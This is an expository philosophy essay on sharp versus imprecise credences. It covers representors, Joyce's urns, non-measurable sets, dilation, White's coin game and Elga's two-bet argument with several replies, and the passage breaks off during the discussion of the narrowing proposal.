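# Sharp versus imprecise credences: dilation, Elga's two bets and the replies

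## What sharp and imprecise credences are

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On classical Bayesian epistemology, the standard theory of rational degrees of belief, a rational person has one exact credence in every proposition she can entertain. Some philosophers and statisticians think that evidence is sometimes too unspecific to support an exact number, and that the right response is then a range of numbers. Their critics reply that people with such ranges learn and choose in ways no rational person would.

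The most familiar example comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. A stranger approaches you in the street and starts pulling things out of a bag: a regular-sized tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? You have no statistics on bags like this one and no symmetry to rely on, as you would with a die, so 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. Lack of evidence can't be the whole problem, because you also know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, and 50% is plainly about right there. Elga feels the appeal of answering the toothpaste question with a range, say from 10% to 80%, but thinks that doing so is a mistake.

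### Ranges and representors

A sharp credence is a single number. An imprecise credence (critics also say "unsharp" or "mushy") is a range such as [0.1, 0.8]. The usual model of a person with imprecise credences is a set of probability functions, called her representor or credal set. Each function assigns a number to every proposition and obeys the ordinary rules: a certain truth gets 1, and when A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" gets the sum of their numbers. Her range for X consists of the values that these functions give to X.

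The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the representor to a committee in which each function is one member's opinion. Whatever holds for every member holds for the person. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of snow in London. If every function makes snow on New Year's Day more likely than snow on Midsummer's Day, then you are more confident of snow on New Year's Day, even if you have no exact credence in either. Where the members disagree, there may be no answer as to which proposition you find more likely.

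A sharp believer who learns E updates by conditionalization. Her new credence in X is her old conditional credence p(X given E), which is p(X and E) divided by p(E). An imprecise believer updates every function in her representor this way, dropping any that gave E probability 0.

Someone's opinion about a proposition can include more than the range of probabilities they give it. Suppose an urn holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. The range for blue is [0, 2/3], and so is the range for yellow. Those two ranges don't show that every function in the set gives "blue or yellow" exactly 2/3. Even listing the range for every proposition, including compound ones, isn't enough. Dorr (2024), in *Does Non-Measurability Favour Imprecision?*, repeats an example of the statistician Peter Walley's with three propositions, exactly one of which is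 true. One function gives A, B and C the probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and another gives them 1/3, 0 and 2/3. The smaller of two sets contains all mixtures of these functions. The larger set contains all mixtures of these two and a third function, which gives A, B and C the probabilities 2/3, 0 and 1/3. Both sets give every proposition the same range. But every function in the smaller set makes A more probable than B by exactly 1/3, while the third function makes the difference 2/3.

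### Joyce's urns

Defenders of imprecise credences have to show that ranges do something a well-chosen sharp function can't. James Joyce, one of the main defenders, uses an example with three urns of black and white balls. You know that half the balls in the first urn are black. You know that the second was picked at random from eleven urns, whose shares of black balls go from none to all in steps of a tenth. You know nothing about the share of black balls in the third. What is your credence, for each urn, that a ball drawn from it will be black?

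Your sharp credence that a ball will be black is 0.5 for both the half-black urn and the randomly picked urn, since the eleven shares of black balls average one half. A sharp believer can still capture the difference between your opinions about the two urns. If you draw a black ball and put it back, your credence that the next ball from the same urn will be black stays at 0.5 for the half-black urn but rises to 0.7 for the randomly picked one, because a black ball is more likely to have come from an urn with many of them. (The squares of the eleven shares average 0.35, and 0.35 divided by 0.5 is 0.7.) The amount of evidence behind a credence shows in how easily the credence moves, so you don't need a range of credences to represent it.

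The unknown urn is harder. The evidence about the randomly picked urn is specific as well as balanced, because it fixes a probability for each possible mixture of balls. The evidence about the unknown urn is balanced only because we have no information about which mixture it contains. Still, 0.5 again looks like the obvious answer, since nothing favours black over white.

Joyce objects that sharp credences commit you to far too many opinions. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, quotes his version of the objection, which uses a coin of unknown bias. If you spread your credence evenly over all the possible biases, you are committed to a probability of exactly 17/101 for fewer than 17 heads in a hundred tosses. That is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die, so you must think it a mistake to bet $100 on the die when you could have bet it on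 the tosses. Joyce thinks complete ignorance about a coin can't justify that opinion. He would put into the representor every function that your evidence doesn't exclude, which for the coin may mean a range of [0, 1].

The urns also show how conditionalization works on a set of credence functions. Suppose that the urn in front of you is either the half-black one or the randomly picked one, and that you have no idea how likely each is. A simple representor for this case contains two functions, each assigning credence 1 to a different urn. Both assign 0.5 to black on the second draw, so your credence in black starts out sharp. After a black ball on the first draw, they assign 0.5 and 0.7, and after a white one, 0.5 and 0.3. Your range of credences widens whichever colour you draw first. This effect is called dilation, and critics count it against imprecise credences in general.

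### Permission, requirement and human limits

Defenders of imprecise credences make different claims, and some of these are about psychology. As Carr remarks, there is typically no real difference in a human mind between a credence of .8 and one of .8000000000000001, and a range may describe us better. Elga doesn't dispute this. He attacks a thesis about perfect rationality, which holds that even if the person watching the stranger had all the computers and brain upgrades she wanted, an exact number would still look like the wrong response to the bag.

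Some of those who do mean a norm of rationality hold only that it permits imprecise credences. Joyce holds that unspecific evidence requires them, so he needs to say how wide the range should be. One proposal is the chance grounding thesis, which Roger White formulated without endorsing. On this thesis, your range should cover every chance that your evidence leaves open. Joyce accepts a weaker version, which applies only when such an interval of chances is all the evidence you have. Mahtani illustrates the difference with a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. If you know nothing else, your range should run from 0.2 to 0.8. If you also know that the coin came at random from a bag in which every bias towards heads has a matching bias towards tails, the case is like that of the randomly picked urn, and Joyce allows you a credence of exactly 0.5.

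Elga denies that imprecise credences are even permissible, since he holds that perfect rationality requires sharp ones. He leaves open whether the same evidence can permit several different sharp credences, so one rational person might be at 30% for toothpaste and another at 60%. Carr defends the weaker claim that a sharp credence is always permissible. You could accept that and still think Elga is wrong, because the evidence might permit imprecise credences as well.

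### Carr's alternative

If 0.54 is an arbitrary credence for toothpaste, the range [0.2, 0.8] seems arbitrary too. Evidence too unclear to favor 0.54 over 0.55 is hardly clear enough to favor an upper limit of 0.8 over one of 0.80001. Carr considers three replies. A defender of ranges can say that both limits are permissible, but then a defender of sharp credences can say the same about single numbers. He can retreat to [0, 1] wherever he doesn't know the chances, but people almost never know the chances, so he would have [0, 1] for nearly everything. Or he can give some functions in the set more weight than others, so that the range fades out at its edges.

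The last of these is the natural move, and Carr asks what the weights are. A rational person already has credences about which credences her evidence supports, and the weights seem to be exactly those. Suppose she gives 1/4 to the hypothesis that her evidence supports a credence of 0.2, 1/2 to 0.5, and 1/4 to 0.8. The weighted average is 0.5, and she can bet on that, so the set plays no further role. Her uncertainty is as real as Joyce wanted it to be, but it is ordinary uncertainty about what her evidence supports. She can favour the hundred tosses over the die by 1/606 while doubting that her evidence justifies doing so.

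Carr doesn't say what credence to have in the toothpaste example. She couldn't do so consistently, because on her view you should withhold judgement about which credence is rational. But this leaves the person in the street acting on a number they can't defend.

Most people will come up with a best guess if forced to, but a defender of imprecision can argue that the guess needn't have been their credence all along. Someone who can't say how to weigh the considerations for and against toothpaste usually can't say how to weigh the rival weightings either, so the 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 above need the same justification that 0.5 lacked. Equal weights don't solve the problem, because the result depends on what she spreads them over. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, her credence that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre is 1/2 if she spreads it evenly over lengths,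 1/4 if over the areas of the faces and 1/8 if over volumes. On this view, the vague ends of a range are a tolerable defect in the model, like the missing boundary of the word "heap", while settling on one number inside the range adds an opinion that nothing supports.

Indecision also behaves differently from a middling credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that slightly improving one of two goods breaks the tie if you were indifferent between them, but may leave you just as undecided if you can't compare them. This is evidence against the idea that everyone has a sharp credence deep down. It is a weaker objection to Carr, who needs to show only that having one is permissible.

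### Propositions with no sharp probability

Isaacs, Hajek and Hawthorne, in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances*, argue that sharp credences are sometimes impossible. On a fair spinner, the probability that the pointer stops in some part of the rim is that part's share of the circumference. But mathematicians can prove that some sets of points, called non-measurable, have no well-defined length. One kind is a Vitali set. Rotating it through different rational fractions of a turn gives an infinite sequence of copies that don't overlap and together make up the rim. Since the spinner is fair, each copy should get the same probability. If that probability is 0, the total is 0, and if it is more than 0, the total is infinite. But the total should be 1, because the pointer has to stop somewhere. So no number can be the probability that the pointer stops in a Vitali set.

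You can still bound such a set from inside and outside with measurable sets. In the worst case, every measurable set inside it has length 0 and every measurable set containing it has the full length of the rim, which suggests a range of [0, 1]. Isaacs and colleagues say that an imprecise probability here is better than the alternative, which is no probability at all, and that the problem also affects apparently mundane propositions.

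Dorr replies with a learning problem. Two spinners look alike, and each has a lamp. The boring spinner's lamp lights when the pointer stops in a certain third of the rim, and the interesting spinner's lamp lights when the pointer stops in a maximally non-measurable set of points on the rim. A fair coin decides which spinner you get. You spin it thirty times and the lamp lights ten times, which is the proportion you would expect from the boring spinner. You should now be more confident that you have the boring spinner.

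If you use the ranges that Isaacs and colleagues recommend, you can't become confident that the spinner is the boring one. Every sequence of results has a lower chance of 0 and an upper chance of 1 on the interesting spinner. Suppose you start with a credence of 1/2 in "boring" and the lamp stays off on the first spin, which had a probability of 2/3 on the boring spinner. The lower end of your range for "boring" is calculated with the upper chance, so it drops to (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1), or 2/5. The upper end is calculated with the lower chance, so it rises to 1. If the lamp had lit, the lower end would have dropped further, to 1/4. Each later spin lowers it again, whatever the result. After n spins with the lamp off m times, it is 2^m / (2^m + 3^n), which is about five in a billion after thirty spins with the lamp off twenty times.

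Dorr tries several repairs. One treats the interesting spinner as having some fixed but unknown chance on every spin. But if the light comes on in ten of 29 spins, a chance of 10/29 fits the record slightly better than 1/3 does, and the lower end of the range is still a little under a half. Another repair discards the functions that gave the results a low probability before conditionalizing the rest. This makes things worse, because the remaining functions are those on which the results were most probable given the interesting spinner. Simply accepting the result would also be a serious problem, because a physicist who gave any credence at all to imprecise chances of neutron decay could never become more confident of any hypothesis about those chances, however many neutrons she observed.

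Dorr concludes that a credence should lie within the known range of chances but needn't fill it, so a sharp credence is still allowed. He also gives up some of the symmetry and addition principles that ruled out a sharp number for the Vitali set. That is a real drawback, but assigning such sets imprecise probabilities has one too. *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities* (2024) proves that in a bounded three-dimensional space this proposal must break one of two basic rules for comparing probabilities. Either "at most as probable as" is no longer transitive, or adding the same separate possibility to both sides of a comparison can change it. The non-measurable cases give us a reason to doubt that every proposition needs a sharp credence, but they don't show that a range is a good replacement.

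### Two rules for choosing

A person with a sharp credence picks the option with the highest expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. With a representor, each option has one expected value per function, and the best option can differ from one function to another. Suppose your range for X is [0.1, 0.8], and someone offers you a bet that wins $2 if X is true and loses $1 otherwise. For a function that gives X probability p, the bet's expected value in dollars is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which ranges from −$0.70 to $1.40 across your representor. Declining is worth $0 whatever p is, so it is the better option when p is below 1/3, and the bet is better when p is above 1/3.

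E-admissibility, a condition due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if at least one function in the representor gives it the highest expected value. Here it permits both accepting and declining the bet. (Levi's full theory can add further tests.) Maximin expected utility picks the option whose lowest expected value across the representor is highest. The lowest expected value is −$0.70 for accepting the bet and $0 for declining, so this rule requires you to decline.

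Maximin can make sense of a pattern of preferences that sharp credences can't. With the earlier urn of thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No one with sharp credences who maximizes expected value has both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. For a prize of one dollar, the lowest expected values are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue", so maximin recommends the bets these people prefer, while E-admissibility only permits them.

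Much of the resistance to imprecise credences starts from rules like these. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) lists Elga, White and Dorr among those who reject such credences on the ground that no plausible rule connects them with action. Elga's argument needs only two bets, offered one right after the other.

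## Dilation and White's coin game

The urns above showed a mild form of dilation, because a black ball moved only the upper end of the range. On the strict definition, every possible outcome must widen the range at both ends.

In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler work through an example of Walley's in which someone tosses a fair coin twice. You know that each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. But the outcome of the second toss may depend on the first, and you know nothing about the direction or strength of the dependence. The probability b that both tosses land heads can therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2.

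If you learn that the second toss landed heads, the probability that the first did too is b divided by 1/2, or 2b, so your credence in heads on the first toss goes from exactly 1/2 to [0, 1]. If you learn instead that the second toss landed tails, the probability of heads on the first is (1/2 − b) divided by 1/2, or 1 − 2b, and the range is again [0, 1]. At one extreme the second toss always matches the first, and at the other it never does. Not knowing the value of b didn't affect your credence beforehand, because the first toss had a probability of 1/2 whatever b was. Once you know how the second toss landed, one extreme makes heads on the first toss certain and the other rules it out.

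### Which sets dilate

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, proved several results about when dilation occurs. These results depend on stochastic independence. Two propositions are independent on a probability function if the probability that both are true is the product of their separate probabilities. Learning that one is true then does not change the probability of the other.

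A closed and convex set (one that includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members) can dilate only if, for each possible answer, some function in the set makes the answer and the proposition independent. In Walley's example, the function with b = 1/4 does this. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee dilation. Dilation is guaranteed if, for each answer, some function that gives the proposition its lowest probability before you learn anything correlates it negatively with that answer, and some function that gives it its highest probability correlates it positively. Every function in Walley's example gives heads on the first toss 1/2, so 1/2 is both the lowest and the highest value, and it's enough that some functions have b below 1/4 and others have b above it.

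Dilation can't occur if every function in your representor makes what you learn independent of what you were wondering about. So dilation always involves some possible connection between the two.

Pedersen and Wheeler tried to find a condition that was both necessary and sufficient for dilation. They proposed that, for each answer, the functions close to the proposition's lowest probability after that answer must correlate the two negatively, and those close to its highest must correlate them positively. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, show that this isn't sufficient, using two functions and their mixtures. The two functions initially give a proposition probabilities of 5/8 and 1/4, which become 3/11 and 5/6 after one answer, and 12/13 and 1/18 after the other. This example meets the condition, but the first answer changes the range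 from [1/4, 5/8] to [3/11, 5/6], which isn't dilation because the lower end rises. Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, accept the counterexample to sufficiency, but their condition is still necessary.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman also looked for sets around the uniform distribution, on which all possibilities are equally probable, that never dilate. Of the standard kinds, only density-ratio neighbourhoods qualify. Such a set contains every probability function on which no possibility is more than k times as probable as any other. If a proposition is true on m possibilities and false on n, its odds in this set range from m/n divided by k to m/n times k. Learning an answer changes m/n, which moves both ends of the range in the same direction, so the range can't widen at both.

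### The coin game

White introduced many philosophers to dilation with a game in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). You have no idea whether some proposition p is true, but the person running the game knows. She takes a fair coin, paints over it so that you can't tell heads from tails, and writes "p" on one side and "not-p" on the other. You know that she wrote the true one on the heads side. She tosses the coin and you see it land with "p" facing up. How confident should you now be that it landed heads?

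Take one function in your representor, and let x be the probability that it gives p. The toss is fair and doesn't depend on whether p is true, so there are four cases:

| Coin | Truth | Side facing up | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | p | "p" | x/2 |
| Heads | not-p | "not-p" | (1 − x)/2 |
| Tails | p | "not-p" | x/2 |
| Tails | not-p | "p" | (1 − x)/2 |

The coin lands "p" in two of these cases, whose probabilities add up to 1/2. It landed heads in one of them, with probability x/2. So the probability of heads given that the coin lands "p" is x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x, the probability of p. By the same calculation, the probability of heads given that it lands "not-p" is 1 − x. If your range for p is [0.1, 0.8], it stays the same whichever side you see, but your credence in heads goes from 1/2 to [0.1, 0.8] when you see "p" and to [0.2, 0.9] when you see "not-p".

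This is Walley's example in another form, with p in place of "the two tosses match". If you learn that the second toss landed heads, you learn that the first landed heads if and only if the two tosses match.

White sets out five claims that can't all be true:

1. Before the toss, your credence in p is imprecise.
2. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 1/2.
3. After you see the coin land, your credence in p equals your credence in heads.
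4. Seeing it land doesn't change your credence in p.
5. Seeing it land doesn't change your credence in heads.

Nobody in this debate disputes that your credence in heads should be 1/2 before you toss a coin you know to be fair. Once you know that p is true if and only if the coin landed heads, your credences in p and heads must be equal. Topey explains in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that if seeing the coin land sharpened your imprecise credence in p to 1/2, it would have to do so whichever side came up, so you might as well have started at 1/2. A coin toss could also then give you an exact opinion on any question. The remaining options are to give up the imprecise credence in p, as White does, or to give up the claim that your credence in heads stays at 1/2, as Joyce does.

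### Whether the landing is evidence

White's first objection to Joyce's way out is that you know the chance of heads. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, you should match your credence to a known chance unless you have evidence that bears more directly on the outcome. You have no idea whether p is true, so seeing "p" doesn't seem to give you such evidence.

But it is evidence for anyone who has an opinion about p. If you were certain of p, seeing "p" would tell you that the coin landed heads. If your credence in p were exactly 0.8, your credence in heads should rise to 0.8, without violating the Principal Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the landing is irrelevant to heads only for someone whose credence in p is exactly 1/2. Joyce, quoted by Pedersen and Wheeler, similarly says that one event can be uninformative about another either because the two are independent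 or because they may interact in some way you don't know about. If you are ignorant about p, he says, "there is no justification for treating the events as independent".

I think Joyce has the stronger argument here, because when White appeals to irrelevance, he in effect assumes that your credence in p should have been 1/2 all along.

But this reply doesn't remove all of the intuition. You might have expected your knowledge of the coin to outweigh your ignorance about p, but instead your credence about the coin becomes imprecise too.

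According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum argue that the coin game seems odd because you learn a biconditional, a statement that one thing is true if and only if another is, and updating on one is unintuitive even with sharp credences. Suppose your credence is 0.5 in heads and 0.8 in p, and you learn that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true. The probability that both are true was 0.4 and the probability that both are false was 0.1, so your new credence in each is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Your credence in heads rises to 0.8 while your credence in p stays the same, though you might have expected both to end up somewhere in between. If we find that surprising, our surprise at the imprecise case is weak evidence against imprecision. Their explanation may not cover every case, though, because the range also widens in the urn example, where nobody announces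 a biconditional.

### Attempts to block dilation

Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce both go wrong, because when credences are imprecise, an answer can be irrelevant to a proposition without being independent of it. They call an answer irrelevant if the range for the proposition is the same before you learn the answer, after you learn it, and after you learn its opposite. Imagine four functions that each give "yes" a probability of 1/2. The first gives the proposition 0.3 after either answer, and the second gives it 0.7 after either. The third gives it 0.3 after "yes" and 0.7 after "no", and the fourth does the reverse. The range is 0.3 to 0.7 both before and after either answer, so the answer is irrelevant, but the proposition depends on it in the third and fourth functions.

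They argue that White is wrong to infer independence from irrelevance, and that Joyce is wrong to think imprecise credences force him to accept dilation. They call dilation proper if the representor correctly reflects what the agent knows about how the events are related, and improper if the representor leaves some of that knowledge out. An agent who knows that the landing is irrelevant to heads should build this into her representor, and her credence in heads then needn't dilate.

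This helps less in the coin game than it seems to. For your credence in heads to stay at exactly 1/2 whichever way the coin lands, every function must give heads 1/2 after each landing. Heads and the landing are then independent on every function, so by the derivation above every function gives p exactly 1/2. Irrelevance implies independence on every function when the credence is sharp before and after. To keep both the 1/2 for heads and the range for p, you would have to do something other than conditionalize every function. Pedersen and Wheeler hold that knowledge of irrelevance should override dilation when you update, but they then need to explain how your credences in p and heads can differ when you know that the two are equivalent.

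Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two general strategies for avoiding dilation: changing the update rule, and restricting which representors count as reasonable. Both have drawbacks in the coin game. Whatever the update rule, p and heads must end up with the same credence, so a rule that keeps heads at 1/2 must also set p to 1/2. Requiring the representor to be a density-ratio neighbourhood would prevent dilation, but only by making your credence in heads imprecise from the start, even though the coin is fair. With the four cases in the table and k = 2, heads and p both have the range [1/3, 2/3], and both keep it whichever way the coin lands.

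### Reflection

White's second objection uses Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, on which your credence now should match the credence you expect to reach later by rational learning. The argument is simplest when the range for p is symmetrical around 1/2. White uses [0, 1], but [0.2, 0.8] works as well. Your range for heads will then be [0.2, 0.8] after either landing, and you know this in advance. So Reflection seems to require that range now, before the toss, for a coin you know to be fair. That would be absurd. (With [0.1, 0.8] the two later ranges differ, and the principle would need restating before it applied.)

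Reflection has exceptions, such as when you expect to forget something or to think badly, but the coin game isn't one of them. Joyce replies that you aren't bound to reach any single state of opinion about heads. A function that gives p 0.8 gives heads 0.8 after "p" and 0.2 after "not-p". These two results are equally likely, so they average 0.5, which is the function's initial probability for heads. The same holds for every other function, so each of them satisfies Reflection. The set of functions you have after "p" also differs from the set you have after "not-p", even though both give the same range for heads. Every function gives heads the same probability as p after "p", and the same probability as not-p after "not-p". Bradley and Steele agree with Joyce that the set of functions, not the range, represents your opinion.

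Topey grants that the sets differ but doubts that your attitude to heads does. In Topey's example, Mark can't remember who came to his birthday party. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda was there, 0.7 that Becky was and 0.7 that Carl was. His friend Jill tells him that tomorrow she will reveal either that Amanda was there if and only if Becky was, or that Amanda was there if and only if Carl was. On Topey's figures, Mark's credence that Amanda was there will be 0.5 in either case. His other opinions will depend on which statement he hears, but he should still move to 0.5 today. Topey asks why the difference between the two later states should matter any more in the coin game.

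One answer is that Jill's promise is already evidence. It rules out Becky and Carl both coming without Amanda, which had a probability of about 0.34 if the three decided independently. Mark's 0.3 is therefore out of date before Jill reveals anything, and Reflection only requires him to take account of what he has already heard. A sharp believer who conditionalizes can't expect to end up at 0.5 in every case unless she is at 0.5 now. In the coin game you have no such evidence left to take into account, since every function's current value already equals the average of its later values.

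Topey's second argument is harder to answer. Suppose Joyce is right that your attitude to heads after "p" differs from your attitude to heads after "not-p". After "p", your attitude to heads is the same as your attitude to p, and after "not-p" it is the same as your attitude to not-p. Seeing how the coin lands doesn't change your attitude to p or to not-p. So those two attitudes must have differed before the toss, although you had the same evidence for both, namely none.

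A defender of imprecise credences can accept this conclusion without saying that you favoured p or not-p. Every function in your set gives heads and tails the same probability, but most give p and not-p different ones, so there is no fact about how your confidence in p compares with your confidence in not-p. This reply answers the Reflection argument against Joyce, but it implies that perfectly balanced ignorance doesn't make you equally confident in both sides of a question, and anyone drawn to White's view will think it should.

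Dilation also undermines a simple argument for ranges, that a narrow one represents a lot of evidence and a wide one very little. You know more after the toss than before it, but your range for heads is wider. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that the width of a range therefore can't measure the amount of evidence behind it. Some decision rules recommend paying to avoid seeing how the coin landed.

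### A million coins

White's remaining objection comes from playing the game many times. With a single coin and a single proposition, repetition causes little trouble, because your ranges for the tosses all come from the same ignorance about p. Suppose the coin lands "p" sixty times in a hundred tosses. Either all sixty landed heads or all sixty landed tails, so there were sixty heads or forty. Had it landed "p" fifty times, you would know that there were exactly fifty heads, even though your range for heads on each toss was as wide as your range for p.

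The result is different with a million fair coins and a million unrelated propositions. Suppose your range for each proposition is [0.1, 0.8], and your representor contains every combination of values within those ranges, treating the propositions as independent. Before the tosses, you are almost certain that about half the coins will land heads. You then see that half the coins show their proposition and half show its negation. One function in your representor gives 0.8 to every proposition that came up and 0.1 to every proposition whose negation came up. On that function, the expected number of heads is 0.8 × 500,000 + 0.9 × 500,000, or 850,000. On the function with these values swapped, it is 150,000. After reading the coins, you therefore have no settled opinion about whether about half of them landed heads.

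The earlier reply to the Reflection argument still applies to each function individually. Before the tosses, every function gave a probability of almost 1 to its later estimate staying close to 500,000. But the representor is so large that, whatever pattern the coins produce, some function will fit it. You can't discard the functions that fit for predicting badly, because every function gave every pattern the same probability.

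You could avoid the result by allowing fewer combinations. If each function had to give all the propositions the same probability, the expected number of heads under a function that gives them 0.8 would be 0.8 × 500,000 + 0.2 × 500,000, which is 500,000 again. But that restriction forces unrelated propositions to have the same probability, and someone who wants her credences to go no further than her evidence has no obvious reason to accept it. Joyce can say that each coin is a case of unknown interaction, and that a million of them are no different in kind. That is consistent, but much harder to believe about a million coins than about one.

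## Elga's two-bet argument and the replies to it

Unlike dilation, which is a problem about learning, Elga's argument is about choice. A bookmaker will offer you two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses you $10 if H is true and wins you $15 otherwise. Bet B wins you $15 if H is true and loses you $10 otherwise. She offers you B immediately after you accept or reject A. You know all this in advance, you care only about money and value every dollar equally, and you learn nothing along the way that changes your opinion about H.

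Let p be the probability of H, and suppose your range for it is [0.1, 0.8].

| Bets you accept | If H | If not H | Expected value | Across your range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25p | −$5 to $12.50 |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | 5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |

If you have a sharp credence p and maximize expected value, you will never reject both bets, because A is worth taking whenever p is below 0.6, B is worth taking whenever p is above 0.4, and every value of p meets at least one of these conditions. With the range [0.1, 0.8], each bet has positive expected value on some functions in your representor and negative expected value on others. But rejecting both is a dominated plan, because accepting both leaves you $5 better off whatever the weather.

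Elga notes that a similar pair of bets exists for any imprecise credence. The bets use two numbers q and r inside the range, with q the smaller. On a function that gives H probability p, a ticket that pays $1 if H is true and costs q is worth p − q, and a ticket that pays $1 if H is false and costs 1 − r is worth r − p. Each value is positive on some functions and negative on others, but buying both tickets gains r − q whether or not H is true. Elga's bets are the case where q is 0.4 and r is 0.6, with payouts of $25.

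Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person in this situation accepts at least one of the bets. He says that anyone who thinks imprecise credences can be rational must give a rule for how they constrain action, and he argues that every such rule fails. Some rules permit you to reject both bets, and others fix your betting so exactly that the imprecision has no point. The remaining rules avoid both faults, but only by making irrelevant facts matter to your beliefs or choices. Sud (2014) observes that most replies dispute one of the conditions that Elga places on an acceptable rule. Sud instead argues that a rule can meet them all.

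### Whether rejecting both bets is irrational

If you apply E-admissibility to one bet at a time, it permits you to reject A, because A's expected value is negative when p is 0.8, and to reject B, because B's expected value is negative when p is 0.1. If you apply it once to all four rows of the table, it forbids rejecting both, because rejecting both is never best. Taking only A is best when p is below 0.4, taking only B is best when p is above 0.6, and taking both is best in between.

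Levi saw this consequence and accepted it. On Elga's account, Levi's full theory permits you to reject both bets, at least given some value judgements. Levi thought this was unavoidable if rational people can have indeterminate probabilities, and that forbidding it would make our judgements of probability too rigid over time. The statistician Teddy Seidenfeld also distinguishes sharply between one choice and a series of choices, and he has no general rule against rejecting both bets. Elga quotes a remark attributed to General Marshall, that a coward is someone who will take neither side of a bet at certain odds, and Seidenfeld's reply that he was sure "cowards may be rational".

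Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about rationality. Among other things, they reject the assumption that your choices, viewed in retrospect, must never add up to a dominated plan. They argue that you can't use this requirement when deciding what to do now, because you can only make the best of the choice in front of you. The payoffs support this argument for bet B. Once you have rejected A, the certain $5 is gone, and accepting B may win you $15 or lose you $10, so accepting it isn't guaranteed to be better than rejecting it. But their defence is less convincing for bet A, because when you decide about A you know that B is coming and can already see that rejecting both bets would certainly leave you worse off than accepting both.

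A similar problem arises with goods that you can't compare. Suppose you have booked a week in the Alps and can't say whether a week in Rome would be better or worse. You may swap the Alps for Rome, and you may then pay $20 to swap back, since $20 is too little to settle the comparison. You end up with your original holiday and $20 less. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, treat imprecise desires alongside imprecise beliefs. If Elga's bets show that rational people have an exact credence in everything, these swaps seem to show that rational people can rank all goods, which is much harder to believe. Elga could answer that you should have noticed that the swaps would lose you money. Although the parallel makes his conclusion look too strong, it gives no reason to think that rejecting both bets is sensible.

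Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise. He asks us to imagine someone who cares only about money, knows that both offers are coming and rejects both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, doubts the premise and offers a weaker principle. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, agrees with Elga and thinks that rejecting both bets would just be stupid, which we can see without a technical sense of "irrational".

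Even a modest view of rationality gives Elga some support. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, holds that under severe uncertainty rationality may do no more than rule out some options. Rejecting both bets is an obvious option to rule out, because you don't need any opinion about H to see that it is worse than accepting both.

### The midpoint rule

Under the midpoint rule, you evaluate bets as if your credence were the middle of your range, which for [0.1, 0.8] is 0.45. Bet A is then worth $3.75 and bet B $1.25, so you accept both. Elga objects that this rule defeats the purpose of having a range. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the next object from the stranger's bag is toothpaste. The rule implies that you should pay up to $45 for it and no more. But it is hard to see how evidence too unspecific to support a credence of exactly 45% could support a price of exactly $45.

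Elga had also written that the midpoint rule makes people bet just as if they had sharp credences. Sarah Moss showed that it doesn't. Elga (2012) accepts the correction in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, and thinks it makes the rule look even worse. Midpoints needn't obey the laws of probability. Suppose a box holds one marble, which is red, blue or yellow, and you know nothing else about it. Your range for each colour might be [0, 1], so all three midpoints are 1/2. If you priced tickets one at a time by the midpoint rule, you would pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the marble is red, and the same for blue and for yellow, so you could pay $150 in total for a guaranteed $100.

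You could avoid this by choosing one function from your representor and always betting by it. Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, doubts that you would then really differ from someone with sharp credences, at least if a person's credences show in how she is disposed to act.

### Narrowing, planning and sequences

Elga wants a rule that forbids rejecting both bets but leaves B optional when someone offers it on its own. He considers three proposals.

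On the narrowing proposal, acting narrows your range of credences. When you reject A, you discard every function on which rejecting it was a mistake, so your range shrinks from [0.1, 0.8] to [0.6, 0.8]. B then has an expected value between $5 and $10, so you must accept it. Elga replies with a case in which your range for rain is wide enough to permit wearing either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. If narrowing were right, putting on the poncho would make you confident of rain and putting on the jacket would make you confident of a dry day, even though your choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

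In another case, from Mahtani, a bookie offers you two tickets that each pay $1 if it rains at midday in London on a particular New Year's Day years from now. One costs 50 cents and the other 51. You buy both on a whim. Five minutes later he comes back, says the betting slips have blown away, and offers you the same tickets again. If your range narrowed when you bought them, you would now be irrational to refuse the cheaper one. Mahtani thinks you could reasonably refuse both.

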